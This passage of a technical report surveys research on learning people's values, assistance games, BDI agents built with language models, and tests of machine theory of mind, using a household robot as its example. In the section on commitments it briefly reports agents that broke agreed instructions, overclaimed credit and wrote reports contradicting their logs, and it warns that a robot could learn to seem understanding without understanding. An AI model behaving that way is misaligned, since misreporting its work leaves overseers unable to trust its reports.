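Learning one person's weights takes many observations. If people fall into groups with similar weights, a robot could place someone new in a group after observing a few of their choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), looks for such groups in data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

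The researchers chose three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. When a route was better on only one of these, they let the model determine which route was more comfortable. The program then alternated between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best predicted their choices and adjusting each group's weights.

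A single value system for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, and three groups matched 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | about 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | about 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups fit information that the program never used. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that the program partly learned the purpose of the trip. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may choose the cheapest train on Saturday. The program may therefore have learned what this report calls a goal rather than a value.

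The comfort group is harder to interpret. When the program used only one group, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers suggest this may be because comfort was undefined in 28% of the comparisons, so the model could fill it in with whatever predicted the choices. If so, the weight on comfort partly reflects other reasons for choosing a train. The study can't rule this out because the travellers never said what comfort meant to them.

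In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method for groups that handles sequences of actions. The tests used simulated firefighters and the car that avoids pedestrians and bumps. Each agent reports which of two trajectories it prefers overall and which better serves each value. The program learns the grounding, the groups and a policy for each group at the same time, while the agents continue to compare trajectories that its current policies produce.

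Those continued questions were essential. An earlier version, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, matched 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences in a separate test set, but policies trained on its rewards were incompetent. The new version matched 96.8%, and its policies were close to optimal. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward steers it towards situations where that reward is too high, and these may be rare in a fixed set of comparisons. Designers therefore need to test how the robot acts on what it has learned, even when it predicts preferences accurately.

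The new version still had problems. Sometimes it found two value systems that led to the same behaviour, and fewer than half of the firefighting policies it chose for its groups were exactly optimal for any weights. The comparisons also came from simulated agents, which don't tire of answering as people do.

All three studies assume that values can be combined in a weighted sum and that people mean the same thing by each value. Neither assumption can be relied on in a shared house. Ana may think that a fair division of the robot's time means equal hours, while her neighbour thinks it means help in proportion to need. A model that used one grounding of fairness for both would represent their disagreement about what fairness is as a difference in how much they care about it.

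### Acting for someone whose reward is unknown

In the methods so far, the robot first learns and then acts. An assistance game combines the two. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Unlike the considerate robot described earlier, it has no separate reward to weigh against hers.

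This changes how both players should behave. Suppose Ana buys coffee on Monday, and the robot buys it for the next ten days. The robot thinks she is equally likely to care only about fairness or only about taste. These are the rewards for one day:

| Coffee | If she cares about fairness | If she cares about taste |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and tasty | 5 | 5 |
| Fair but bland | 4 | 0 |
| Tasty but unfair | 0 | 4 |

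Ana and the robot both know that the first coffee will sell out on Monday. If Ana ignores the robot, she buys that coffee whatever she cares about, and the robot learns nothing. It must then guess between the other two, so the expected total is $5 + 10 \times 2 = 25$. If she cares about fairness and buys the bland coffee on Monday, she loses 1 unit that day, but the robot learns what to buy and the total is $4 + 10 \times 4 = 44$.

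Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can be worse for both the human and the robot than if the human takes the robot's learning into account. In the best solutions, the human may teach and the robot may learn actively. In the example, the robot could ask Ana which she cares about, which would bring the total to 45 minus a penalty for bothering her. A robot that simply maximised the average reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, would have no reason to ask, because the theorem applies to a robot that has finished learning.

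Finding the best pair of policies means solving a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state includes $\theta$. This simplifies the problem in theory, but POMDPs are hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that even a method with an exponential improvement over the direct approach is too slow to plan a robot's help while the robot is running. The paper gives a fast, exact solution for the special case in which one step resolves the robot's uncertainty. The coffee example is like this, since Monday's purchase can settle the question.

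*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly and both have to learn. Over $T$ rounds, the players' total shortfall, measured against about 63% of the best achievable result, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links the human's actions to the robot's policies, the total grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. This suggests that a short conversation at the start could greatly reduce the observation needed, though Ana would have to remember the code.

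### A game with more goals than anyone could list

Most experiments on assistance games have used only a few possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a far larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a structure in Minecraft. Only the human can see the target structure. There are around $10^{400}$ possible targets, so the assistant can't compare its observations with each one in turn, as a goal recogniser with a list of goals would.

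Instead, a neural network learns to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next action. The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated human that had learned to build by imitation, on structures not used in training. The assistant completed 27% of the target structure itself on average, while the simulated human took 158 actions. It was more effective than an assistant trained with carefully tuned PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

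This is strong evidence that an assistant doesn't need a short list of goals in order to help, but weaker evidence about values, because a target structure is a goal. The assistant learns where the next block should go, but not whether the builder cares about beauty, speed or doing the work herself. If she enjoys placing the blocks, an assistant that places a quarter of them makes the game worse for her but is still scored as successful.

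The framework also allows a broader view, in which a designer lets $\theta$ stand for the weights in a value system and uses a learned grounding to score each outcome. The robot would then be uncertain about how much Ana values independence, which would give it a reason to hold back or ask before doing things for her. The game would still need a model of how she chooses. If the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it would take each purchase she made herself as further evidence that buying her biscuits helped her, and it would keep buying them.

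When the robot serves several people, they may mislead it about what they want, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Suppose the robot decides how to spend the afternoon by adding up the rewards of Ana and her neighbour. If the neighbour slightly prefers having his windows cleaned, he gains by acting as if he were desperate for it.

Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing for themselves, and a robot then acts for the whole group. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose something worse for themselves, which makes them less tempted to do it. For example, a neighbour can easily say that clean windows matter more to him than anything else, but he is less likely to spend his own morning cleaning them to prove it.

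## Adding learned components and language models to BDI agents

The methods in the last section can learn what Ana cares about, but they don't give the robot plans that a person can read or commitments that it keeps. A BDI robot has both but doesn't learn. Designers can combine the two approaches by keeping the BDI interpreter in control of the robot and replacing some of the interpreter's hand-written parts with learned ones.

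### Where learning can enter the cycle

In their October 2025 survey, Agiollo and Omicini sort 98 papers on such agents by the part of the cycle that uses machine learning. These are the main parts (a paper can count towards several):

| Part of the cycle | What the learned component does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | turns images or text into beliefs | 8 |
| Belief revision | changes beliefs when new information arrives | 7 |
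| Belief representation | stores, updates or adds to beliefs | 46 |
| Option generation | proposes goals | 0 |
| Intention filtering | selects which goals to commit to | 3 |
| Planning | writes, chooses or repairs plans | 62 |
| Acting | checks whether the agent has reached its goal | 5 |

Suppose Ana is shivering in her chair. A vision model could turn the camera image into the belief `cold(ana)`. Another component could propose the goal of warming her up, a third could choose between fetching a blanket and turning up the heating, and a learned policy could control the gripper that picks up the blanket.

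The zero in the table matters for a robot like this because noticing what someone needs before they ask means generating a goal. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided this step because it has to be reliable. The agent shouldn't adopt a goal that conflicts with its beliefs or that it can't achieve.

Little of this work concerns other agents. Going by the survey's descriptions, 14 of the 98 papers deal with theory of mind, and none models another agent's values. The survey may have missed some that do, since its search terms covered beliefs, desires and intentions but not values.

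Most of the agents also stop learning once they are in use. In 73 of the papers, the learned component stays fixed after its initial training. A robot built this way might recognise blankets very well but never get better at telling when Ana is cold.

### Learning when a plan works

A decision tree could stop the tea robot from driving to an empty kettle base every Tuesday. Each time the robot tries a plan, it records the situation and whether the plan worked. The tree uses these records to find the conditions that best separate successes from failures.

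Suppose the kettle plan has worked on only 1 of 10 Tuesdays but on 57 of 60 other days. The tree splits on the day of the week and predicts a 10% chance of success on Tuesdays and 95% on other days. The robot has in effect learned a new context condition, which a programmer can read. Agiollo and Omicini describe early work of this kind by Airiau and colleagues in 2009, and later work by Singh and colleagues in which the agent kept updating the tree from its experience.

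If the robot treated the new condition as a strict rule, it would never find out that the kettle was back. It could instead choose each plan with a probability proportional to its predicted success. If the flask plan works 80% of the time, the robot will still try the kettle on about one Tuesday in nine.

The tree can also attribute a failure to the wrong plan. If the robot boils the water but drops the cup on the way to Ana, this counts as a failure of the kettle plan, even though the robot failed at a subgoal that the flask plan shares.

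Reinforcement learning can add lookahead as well. The survey lists several agents that use Q-learning or similar methods to choose among plans. A natural way to do this is to treat each plan $p$ as one long action. If the plan takes $k$ steps and earns a total discounted reward of $R$ while it runs, the standard update becomes:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow Q(s,p) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma^k \max_{p'} Q(s',p') - Q(s,p)\,]$$

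Suppose the flask plan gets a reward of 10 because it is fast, but leaves no hot water for Ana's medicine, so the best later return is −5. The kettle plan gets a reward of 8 and leaves the flask full, so the best later return is 5. If $\gamma^k$ is 0.9 for both plans, the estimates approach $10 - 4.5 = 5.5$ for the flask and $8 + 4.5 = 12.5$ for the kettle. The robot learns to choose the kettle plan, which the basic interpreter could not learn to do.

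Anyone can still see that the robot is following the kettle plan to bring Ana tea. But its reason for preferring that plan is now the number 12.5, which doesn't show whether medicine played a part. A designer could recover some of the reason by training a separate Q-function for each value, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The robot could then report that the flask scores well on comfort and badly on health.

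A learned policy can also replace the body of a plan, such as the part that grips a wet cup. The trigger, context condition and final test stay the same, so the interpreter can still start the policy at the right time and check whether it worked. People can't read the steps in between, but few would want to for a task like gripping.

### Team plans with open decisions

*Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2011) combines team plans like those in Tambe's earlier system with a POMDP. The probabilities and rewards are given in advance, so the system calculates the best decisions instead of learning them, but it shows how much a hand-written plan can simplify the problem.

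In one of their two test domains, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory along one of three routes. Some must scout ahead, and these can't carry cargo unless the team reassigns them. A scout may crash without the others noticing. Solving a POMDP for the whole team can in principle give the best action for every helicopter in every situation, but it takes so much computation that earlier experiments often had only two agents.

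Nair and Tambe reduce the computation in three ways:

1. The BDI team plan already fixes almost everything the helicopters do. It leaves open only who takes which role, so the program searches over role assignments instead of complete policies.
2. A BDI agent acts on its current beliefs, however it came to hold them. A helicopter that saw a scout crash and one that heard about it by radio will do the same thing. The program can therefore group together histories that lead to the same beliefs, which made it 12 times faster with seven helicopters.
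3. The plan divides the mission into parts. The program calculates the best possible result for each part and skips any group of assignments that can't beat the best one found so far.

With six helicopters, a method that ignored uncertainty sent one scout along the shortest and most dangerous route. A method that allowed for crashes but assumed the other helicopters would always notice them sent two scouts along the safest route. The full method added a third scout on another route in case a crash went unnoticed. On average, its assignments got the most transports to the destination.

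The second domain was a simulated city with two fires, five fire engines, five ambulances and five trapped civilians. When the civilians were usually concentrated at one fire, an average of 1.54 died under the hybrid's assignments, compared with 1.98 under the method that assumed full information and 3.52 under the team's own program from an earlier rescue competition.

The hybrid also did better than three researchers who knew the simulator. With four civilians at one fire and one at the other, all three researchers sent four ambulances to the first fire and one to the second. A single ambulance wasn't enough to rescue anyone, so the hybrid's split of three and two saved more lives. Three people is a small sample, though, and Nair and Tambe chose the uneven distribution because people find it hard to reason about.

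The results also depend on how accurate the model's probabilities are. In the helicopter domain, errors of 5% to 10% made no difference. In the city, overestimating the chance of fire spreading by 20% made the hybrid no better than the competition program at saving lives.

This hybrid keeps the whole team plan readable, and a developer can inspect each role assignment before using it. The agents don't need to infer what their teammates want because they share one plan and one reward, whereas Ana and the robot share neither.

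### Turning speech into beliefs and goals

About half of the surveyed papers use language models. The most cautious way to add one is to use it as a translator. For example, if Ana says, "I could murder a cup of something, but it's too late for coffee," the model might turn this into the goal `!drink(ana)` and the belief `avoids(ana, coffee)`, which the interpreter can handle. The survey describes two 2025 systems, by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues, in which a language model handles the conversation but ordinary symbolic rules select the plans.

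*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested how well language models translate informal goals for testing video games into PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. The models were usually correct but sometimes made syntax errors or produced false positives. A syntax error is fairly harmless because the interpreter can reject it. A well-formed but wrong goal is worse because the interpreter will accept it, as it would if the model mistranslated Ana's joke about murder. The robot can reduce this risk by repeating the goal back to her before acting.

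Other systems give the language model a larger role. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, in which a model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions of an agent based on Jason. People can still inspect the BDI structure, but it now records the model's choices.

An agent by Ichida and colleagues, also in the survey, goes further and stores its beliefs, plans and intentions as ordinary sentences. This lets a programmer write a plan for when "Ana seems tired", a condition that would be hard to define in AgentSpeak. But nobody can predict exactly when the neural network will classify the condition as met.

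### Plans written by a language model

A language model can also write the plans, including ones that no programmer thought of. But most of the planners in the survey write their plans as plain text, which is hard to check.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how often language models' plans work. The researchers gave four language models 50 tasks in plain language, ten of them impossible. A program checked every action against a formal model of the task, which the language models couldn't see. In the offline version, a language model had to write out the whole plan. In the online version, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation at any point, but any action that wasn't possible at that moment ended the attempt.

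The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, but no combination solved more than 40% online. The online version is not inherently harder, because an agent could read the task, write the same plan it would write offline, and then carry it out. Instead, the agents made changes without first inspecting the environment. More elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens without clearly improving the results.

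These percentages probably underestimate what the best current models can do. The test included a small older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and success varied more between models than between prompting methods.

A BDI agent's context conditions already provide some of what these agents lacked. If a language model writes plans in AgentSpeak and gets the conditions right, the robot won't try to boil a missing kettle. The conditions don't help if the model leaves one out, as it might for a rule Ana has never mentioned.

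The agents also recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. That is a serious problem for commitment, since a single-minded agent is supposed to give up when it believes success is impossible. If it relies on a language model that almost never identifies a goal as impossible, the agent will behave as if it were blindly committed. Proofs about how BDI languages drop failed goals, such as the one for CANPLAN2, no longer apply once a model determines when a goal has failed.

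### Guessing what someone believes and wants

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, use the BDI categories to describe another agent's mind. Two language-model agents talk to each other. The first has a belief, a desire and an intention that the second can't see. In the full version, the second agent does the following on each turn:

1. It keeps three guesses about the other's belief, desire and intention, each with a level of confidence.
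2. It uses its most confident guess to predict what the other will say next.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual reply and scores their similarity from 0 to 1.
4. It asks itself what the other would have said if the guess were wrong, writes that reply too, and scores it in the same way.
5. It uses the scores to decide whether to revise its guesses, and then answers.

Step 4, the counterfactual reflection, guards against the common mistake of treating a reply as evidence for a guess when the reply would have been just as likely under another guess. For example, if the robot guesses that Ana is lonely and correctly predicts that she will say "good morning", this may not be evidence that she is lonely, because she may be just as likely to say it if she isn't.

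Yang and colleagues also reversed some of the hidden beliefs, because language models tended to rely on common sense. This is a useful test for a household robot. Most people who shiver want to be warmer, but Ana may believe a cold room is good for her.

Three people then judged whether the guesses matched the hidden states. These are the results for GPT-4 in two kinds of conversation, as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect performance (the printed tables put them in the column headed "R", but the arithmetic shows which column they are):

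| Guess about the other's | Comforting, without reflection | Comforting, with reflection | Persuading, without reflection | Persuading, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| belief | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| desire | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| intention | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Reflection helped with beliefs and desires but made little difference to intentions. Even with it, most scores were below 0.5.

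In the main result, the full version raised the share of successful conversations from 43% to 55% for comforting and from 45% to 55% for persuading, compared with an agent that kept no guesses. A conversation counted as successful if the first agent decided within ten turns that the other had understood it. These decisions scored between 0.27 and 0.54 when people checked them, so the measure of success was often wrong, and some of the gain may come from the full version sounding more understanding.

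A newer model than GPT-4 would presumably guess better. The measure would still be a problem, because a robot trained to make Ana feel understood could learn to do so without understanding her.

An advantage of this design over a neural network like ToMnet is that a person can read the guesses. Ana could cross out a guess on the list. The confidence levels are less informative than the probabilities in an interactive POMDP, because the language model writes them down without applying Bayes' rule. The list also has no place for values. A designer could easily add one, but a single conversation would rarely contain enough choices to fill it in.

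### Checking beliefs for consistency

A program can also check readable beliefs. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three language-model agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a small simulated city. Each agent could write down its own beliefs and what it expected the others to do. A language model translated the agent's own beliefs into logic, and a solver checked them for contradictions. If it found any, the agent received an explanation and had up to three attempts to revise its beliefs.

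The solver prevented some errors, but vague wording limited its usefulness. Expectations about others sometimes helped the more advanced models coordinate, but weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and got in each other's way. GPT-4o did well in every configuration, even without the extra components. All five models tested are now old, so probably the only result that carries over is that acting on wrong expectations about a teammate can be worse than having none.

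A consistency check also can't detect a false belief that doesn't contradict the agent's other beliefs. "The biscuits are in the tin" and "Ana is in the kitchen" are consistent, even if the language model made up both.

### Values as a character profile

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Who and Where Am I?*, give values their own place in the architecture. Their system, EmbodiedHuman, controls simulated people who explore a house and go about their day. It generates each person's desires and intentions with two functions:

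$$D_t = F_D(V, B_t) \qquad\qquad I_t = F_I(V, D_t, B_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is what the person currently believes about the house, which the program builds from what they have seen. $V$ is their values, given as a written profile of their profession, personality and so on. A language model generates the desires, something none of the 98 surveyed papers did explicitly. For example, someone whose profile says they like exercise may decide to stretch when they find an empty room.

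The equations match this report's distinction between values and goals, since $D_t$ and $I_t$ change over time and $V$ doesn't. But the profile mixes lasting values with preferences and long-term goals, and it doesn't assign them weights. If Ana's profile lists both a love of sweets and concern for her health, the language model determines what she does when she passes the biscuits. The meal robot described earlier needed 30 hand-written numbers, but a person could use them to recalculate its choice.

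The model also needs to be given a person's values to simulate their mind, because it doesn't infer those values from what the person does. A robot could use a profile of Ana to predict what she might want, but it would have to get the profile from somewhere else and correct it when its predictions were wrong.

### A shared vocabulary for reasons

When a robot's beliefs and goals come from several components, it needs a common format for recording how they relate. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) offers an ontology for this, which is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The ontology has 22 kinds and 71 relations, which its designers chose so that a program could answer 18 questions, such as "What beliefs motivated the formation of a given desire?"

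In one example, a banking app reports that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. The record links this event to a belief that Ghadeh wants the money. The belief *motivates* a desire to pay, and the intention to pay *fulfils* that desire. Each item can have a time and a justification. Another relation identifies who holds a belief, so the robot could use the same format for Ana's beliefs without confusing them with its own.

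Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether adding the ontology to GPT-4o's instructions helped it find contradictions. With the ontology, GPT-4o found extra contradictions in two of nine tests, and there was no difference in the other seven. One of the extra contradictions was between buying water filters and being at work, but it seems possible to do both by using a phone. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of feasibility.

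The payment example also shows that a readable record can be wrong. According to the output, the intention to pay triggered the process that generated that intention. The ontology has no rule against incompatible intentions because its designers wanted to keep the vocabulary flexible, but Bratman considered consistency among intentions part of what makes something an intention. None of the 18 questions is about values.

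### Who makes the commitment

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests letting a language model propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine whether to adopt them, how to monitor the results and when to reconsider. Adopting a plan might require a feasibility check or a person's approval. This arrangement resembles Bratman's filter and override, with a language model supplying the options.

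Using BDI terms doesn't by itself provide any of this. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of social behaviour, gives the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and memory to a language model, which returns the action. A person can read all the inputs and the resulting action, but no rule connects them.

The difference matters most for promises. A language model can easily tell Ana it will remind her to take her medicine at six and then keep no record of the promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent can't keep, and cites research on agents that broke instructions they had agreed to follow, claimed too much credit for their work or wrote reports that didn't match their action logs. In a BDI agent, an intention is an entry in the program, so the designer can prevent the robot from saying "I'll remind you" until it has stored the intention and has a plan for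 carrying it out.

Rules of this kind could also help agents judge when to act, pause, change strategy or involve a human. In a review of six fields, Rathnayake (2026) found that agents struggled with these judgements, although they were often competent at their tasks. But the rules depend on the accuracy of the beliefs they check. Suppose the robot's log shows that it fetched a blanket because it believed `cold(ana)`. The log is reliable on this point, because the interpreter checked that belief before choosing the plan. If a language model supplied the belief and explained that Ana had crossed her arms, however, that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

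AgentSpeak already labels a belief with the name of whoever reported it. A designer can label the language model's guesses the same way and write a rule requiring the robot to confirm them before acting on anything important. For the blanket, the robot could read the thermometer or ask Ana whether she is cold.

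## Testing whether an agent reasons about others

A robot that brings Ana a blanket may have inferred that she is cold, or it may have learned to fetch a blanket whenever she crosses her arms. Watching the robot on a winter evening wouldn't show which, because she would probably be crossing her arms from cold. If she crossed them because the robot had annoyed her, it would still fetch a blanket if it had only learned the rule, but not if it had correctly inferred how she felt.

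### The false-belief test

Psychologists designed the false-belief test to solve the same problem with children. In the Sally-Anne story described earlier, a child who says that Sally will look in the basket has either distinguished Sally's belief from the facts or guessed correctly.

This reasoning works for a child who has never heard the story. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that such stories are common in the text language models learn from. A model could therefore pass by remembering the story or its usual plot.

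Researchers can write new stories to prevent this. The program ExploreToM writes stories in which people enter, leave, talk and move objects, and it searches for combinations of these actions that are hard for models. Sahin and colleagues report that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on these stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. So models can learn the task, but part of the gain may come from learning how the program writes stories.

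A single failure also proves little, because both models date from 2024 and adults sometimes fail altered versions of the test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links more robust performance to reasoning.

### Behaviour and mechanism

*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) explains a more basic difficulty that better stories can't remove, which is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Opening a door for a colleague involves theory of mind if you considered what the colleague wants, but not if you open doors for people out of habit.

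Van der Meulen and her co-authors list four misconceptions about theory of mind in AI, one of which is that every social interaction requires it. A program that learned a negotiation game from records of human play did about as well as one with an explicit theory of mind. Maia, a chess program trained on human games, correctly predicts a person's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible moves, though its designers gave it no component for modelling the opponent's thoughts. People also rely on habit until something surprises them, such as a colleague asking them to open a window that is closer to the colleague. Van der Meulen and her co-authors recommend that AI also use habits by default and reason about mental states when the habits fail.

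They also list as a misconception the claim that current systems already have theory of mind. A child's test score is associated with other milestones in social development, but no comparable evidence exists for language models. Models also did much worse when they had to take part in a dialogue than when they answered questions about a story. The researchers still think blanket dismissals of language models go too far, because nobody designed these models for such tasks and children may acquire parts of theory of mind by learning language.

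Habit and theory of mind are harder to tell apart in a neural network than in a person at a door. Maia's designers didn't build in a model of the opponent, but training may have produced something like one. To find out what a network has learned, a tester has to change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

### Switch the mechanism off

If the robot has a separate component for reasoning about Ana, its designer can disable the component and repeat the test. If the robot does just as well, the component wasn't responsible for its success. Montes and colleagues ran this comparison with TomAbd.

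A language model has no such component, but researchers can interfere with parts of its network. Sahin and colleagues did this, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, with attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. They used pairs of stories, such as one in which a character sees an object move and one in which she doesn't. They copied a single head's output from the model's run on one story into its run on the other and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

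Attention heads in the middle layers signalled that a belief no longer matched the world. Heads in later layers then looked up either the object's old location or its new one. When the researchers removed the signal from false-belief stories, the later heads attended more to the object's current location than to where the character had last seen it.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't just recall an answer. But largely the same middle-layer heads were active in two tasks that involve no minds. In one, a photograph still showed where an object used to be. In the other, a copied list in a computer program kept its old values after the original list changed. The signal from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 points on the model's internal scale, while the signal from the belief task shifted them by 20.9 points.

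The model therefore seems to handle beliefs with a general mechanism for outdated representations. This is a reasonable way to predict where Sally will look, but it also shows that the test covers little of theory of mind, because the same mechanism applies to photographs, which have no desires. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

### Change the partner

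An agent that has learned one partner's habits may seem to understand that partner. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models on a simple version of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider scores the opposite. A player who chooses by coin toss averages 0 against any opponent.

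One model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points as seeker and 33.4 as hider against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. Against GPT-5.4 it averaged −8.6 and −17.5, which is worse than it would have done by choosing moves at random. It could exploit a simple pattern but was probably predictable itself. GPT-5.4 is also a harder opponent, so a fairer test would use a new opponent about as hard to predict as the original one.

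This check matters for cooperation too, because two copies of a program tend to make the same choices and so can coordinate without modelling each other. Ana's robot should therefore also be able to help her neighbour, who boils water in a pan.

### Change the goal but keep the first steps

The considerate robot described earlier would fail this check, because it would keep leaving the kettle within reach after Ana's grandson came to stay.

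The test is fair only if the robot has some evidence of the new goal. Suppose Ana fills the kettle in the same way on two evenings, once for tea and once for a hot-water bottle. With no other information, the best the robot can do is wait or prepare for both. But if she mentioned at lunch that her feet get cold in bed, a robot that reasons about goals could fetch the bottle. One that has learned to bring a cup whenever she fills the kettle will bring a cup both times.

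The remark should be new to the robot. If it has often heard Ana mention cold feet just before she used a hot-water bottle, a learned association could explain its success.

### Change the values but keep the goal

Ana and her neighbour both order lentil soup for lunch, Ana mainly for her health and her neighbour mainly to save money. The café has one other dish:

| Dish | Health score | Price on Monday | Price on Tuesday |
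|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 8 | £6 | £6 |
| Meat pie | 3 | £9 | £4 |

On Monday the soup is both healthier and cheaper, so their orders don't show how Ana and her neighbour differ. Suppose Ana would pay £1 for each extra point of health and her neighbour would pay 20p. The soup's five extra points are then worth £5 to her and £1 to him. On Tuesday the pie is £2 cheaper than the soup, so Ana should still order soup and her neighbour should switch to the pie.

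A robot that expects people to repeat their last order will be right about Ana and wrong about her neighbour. One that expects everyone to choose the cheapest dish will make the opposite mistake. A robot that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time, so the tester should use several such pairs. With five pairs, a guessing robot would get them all right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

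The robot also needs a chance to learn what each person cares about, preferably from choices unrelated to lunch. For example, it might see Ana pay for a weekly swim and her neighbour walk across town to save a pound on batteries. If it saw only their lunches, it might learn a rule about food rather than what each person values.

The tester has to set the pie's new price between £1 and £5, because only then would the two people order different dishes. If the pie cost £5.50, the neighbour would save only 50p by switching, which is less than the soup's extra health is worth to him, so he would still order soup.

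Even then, the limits on inferring values from choices apply. The neighbour may be saving for a holiday, which is a goal rather than a value, and might go back to soup when he returns. The study of simulated Shanghai drivers came close to this check by testing the learned weights on random pairs of routes, but all of those choices were about driving.

### Ask for an explanation that predicts a new case

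A robot may say that the neighbour ordered soup because it was cheap, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation like this without using it to predict anything. The tester can ask what the explanation implies for a new case, such as whether the neighbour will take a bus or a taxi to the hospital, and record the answer before he chooses. If the robot says he cares about money but predicts a taxi without giving another reason, its explanation isn't guiding its predictions.

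*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) prompts a model to explain why a teammate gave it a hint and to predict how a teammate will understand a hint the model gives. A tester could compare that prediction with what the teammate does next.

Xie and colleagues could check such reports directly because their simulated opponents had known beliefs. GPT-5.4 was much better at using an opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. When it reported what an opponent expected it to do, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for giving the same fixed answer every time. In a smaller test, the researchers told it the opponent's true beliefs, and it chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%.

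If a system has no way to explain itself, failing this check is weak evidence that it doesn't reason about others. ToMnet, for example, can't describe its reasons in words, but it may still represent something about the agents it observes.

### Seventeen language models play Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi, the card game from the TomAbd experiments. Each team consisted of two to five copies of the same model and played ten games for each team size. They varied how much help the models received:

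- In the Watson setting, a model saw the state of the game and what hints had directly told each player.
- In the Sherlock setting, it also received a list of what each card could still be, advice on strategy and instructions to work out probabilities.
- In the Mycroft setting, it had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew. Only the strongest models played this version.

Models trained to reason before answering generally scored more than 13 points out of 25, while the others generally scored fewer than 10. The best models averaged 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players and more than 23 for the best specialised programs.

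The extra help in the Sherlock setting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 0.6. Among the models without reasoning training, all but one scored lower with the help, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points. The strongest models lost between 1.2 and 3.7 points when they had to keep their own notes instead.

With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 points in teams of three and 17.4 in teams of four, close to TomAbd's 17.97 and 16.50. However, the Grok-3-mini teams kept their points if they lost their last life, whereas a TomAbd team would have scored 0.

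The scores don't measure theory of mind alone. Even in the Watson setting, the prompt tells each model what its teammates know about their own cards, because models gave redundant hints without this information. Scores drop in the Mycroft setting partly because tracking this knowledge is hard and partly because models make ordinary memory errors.

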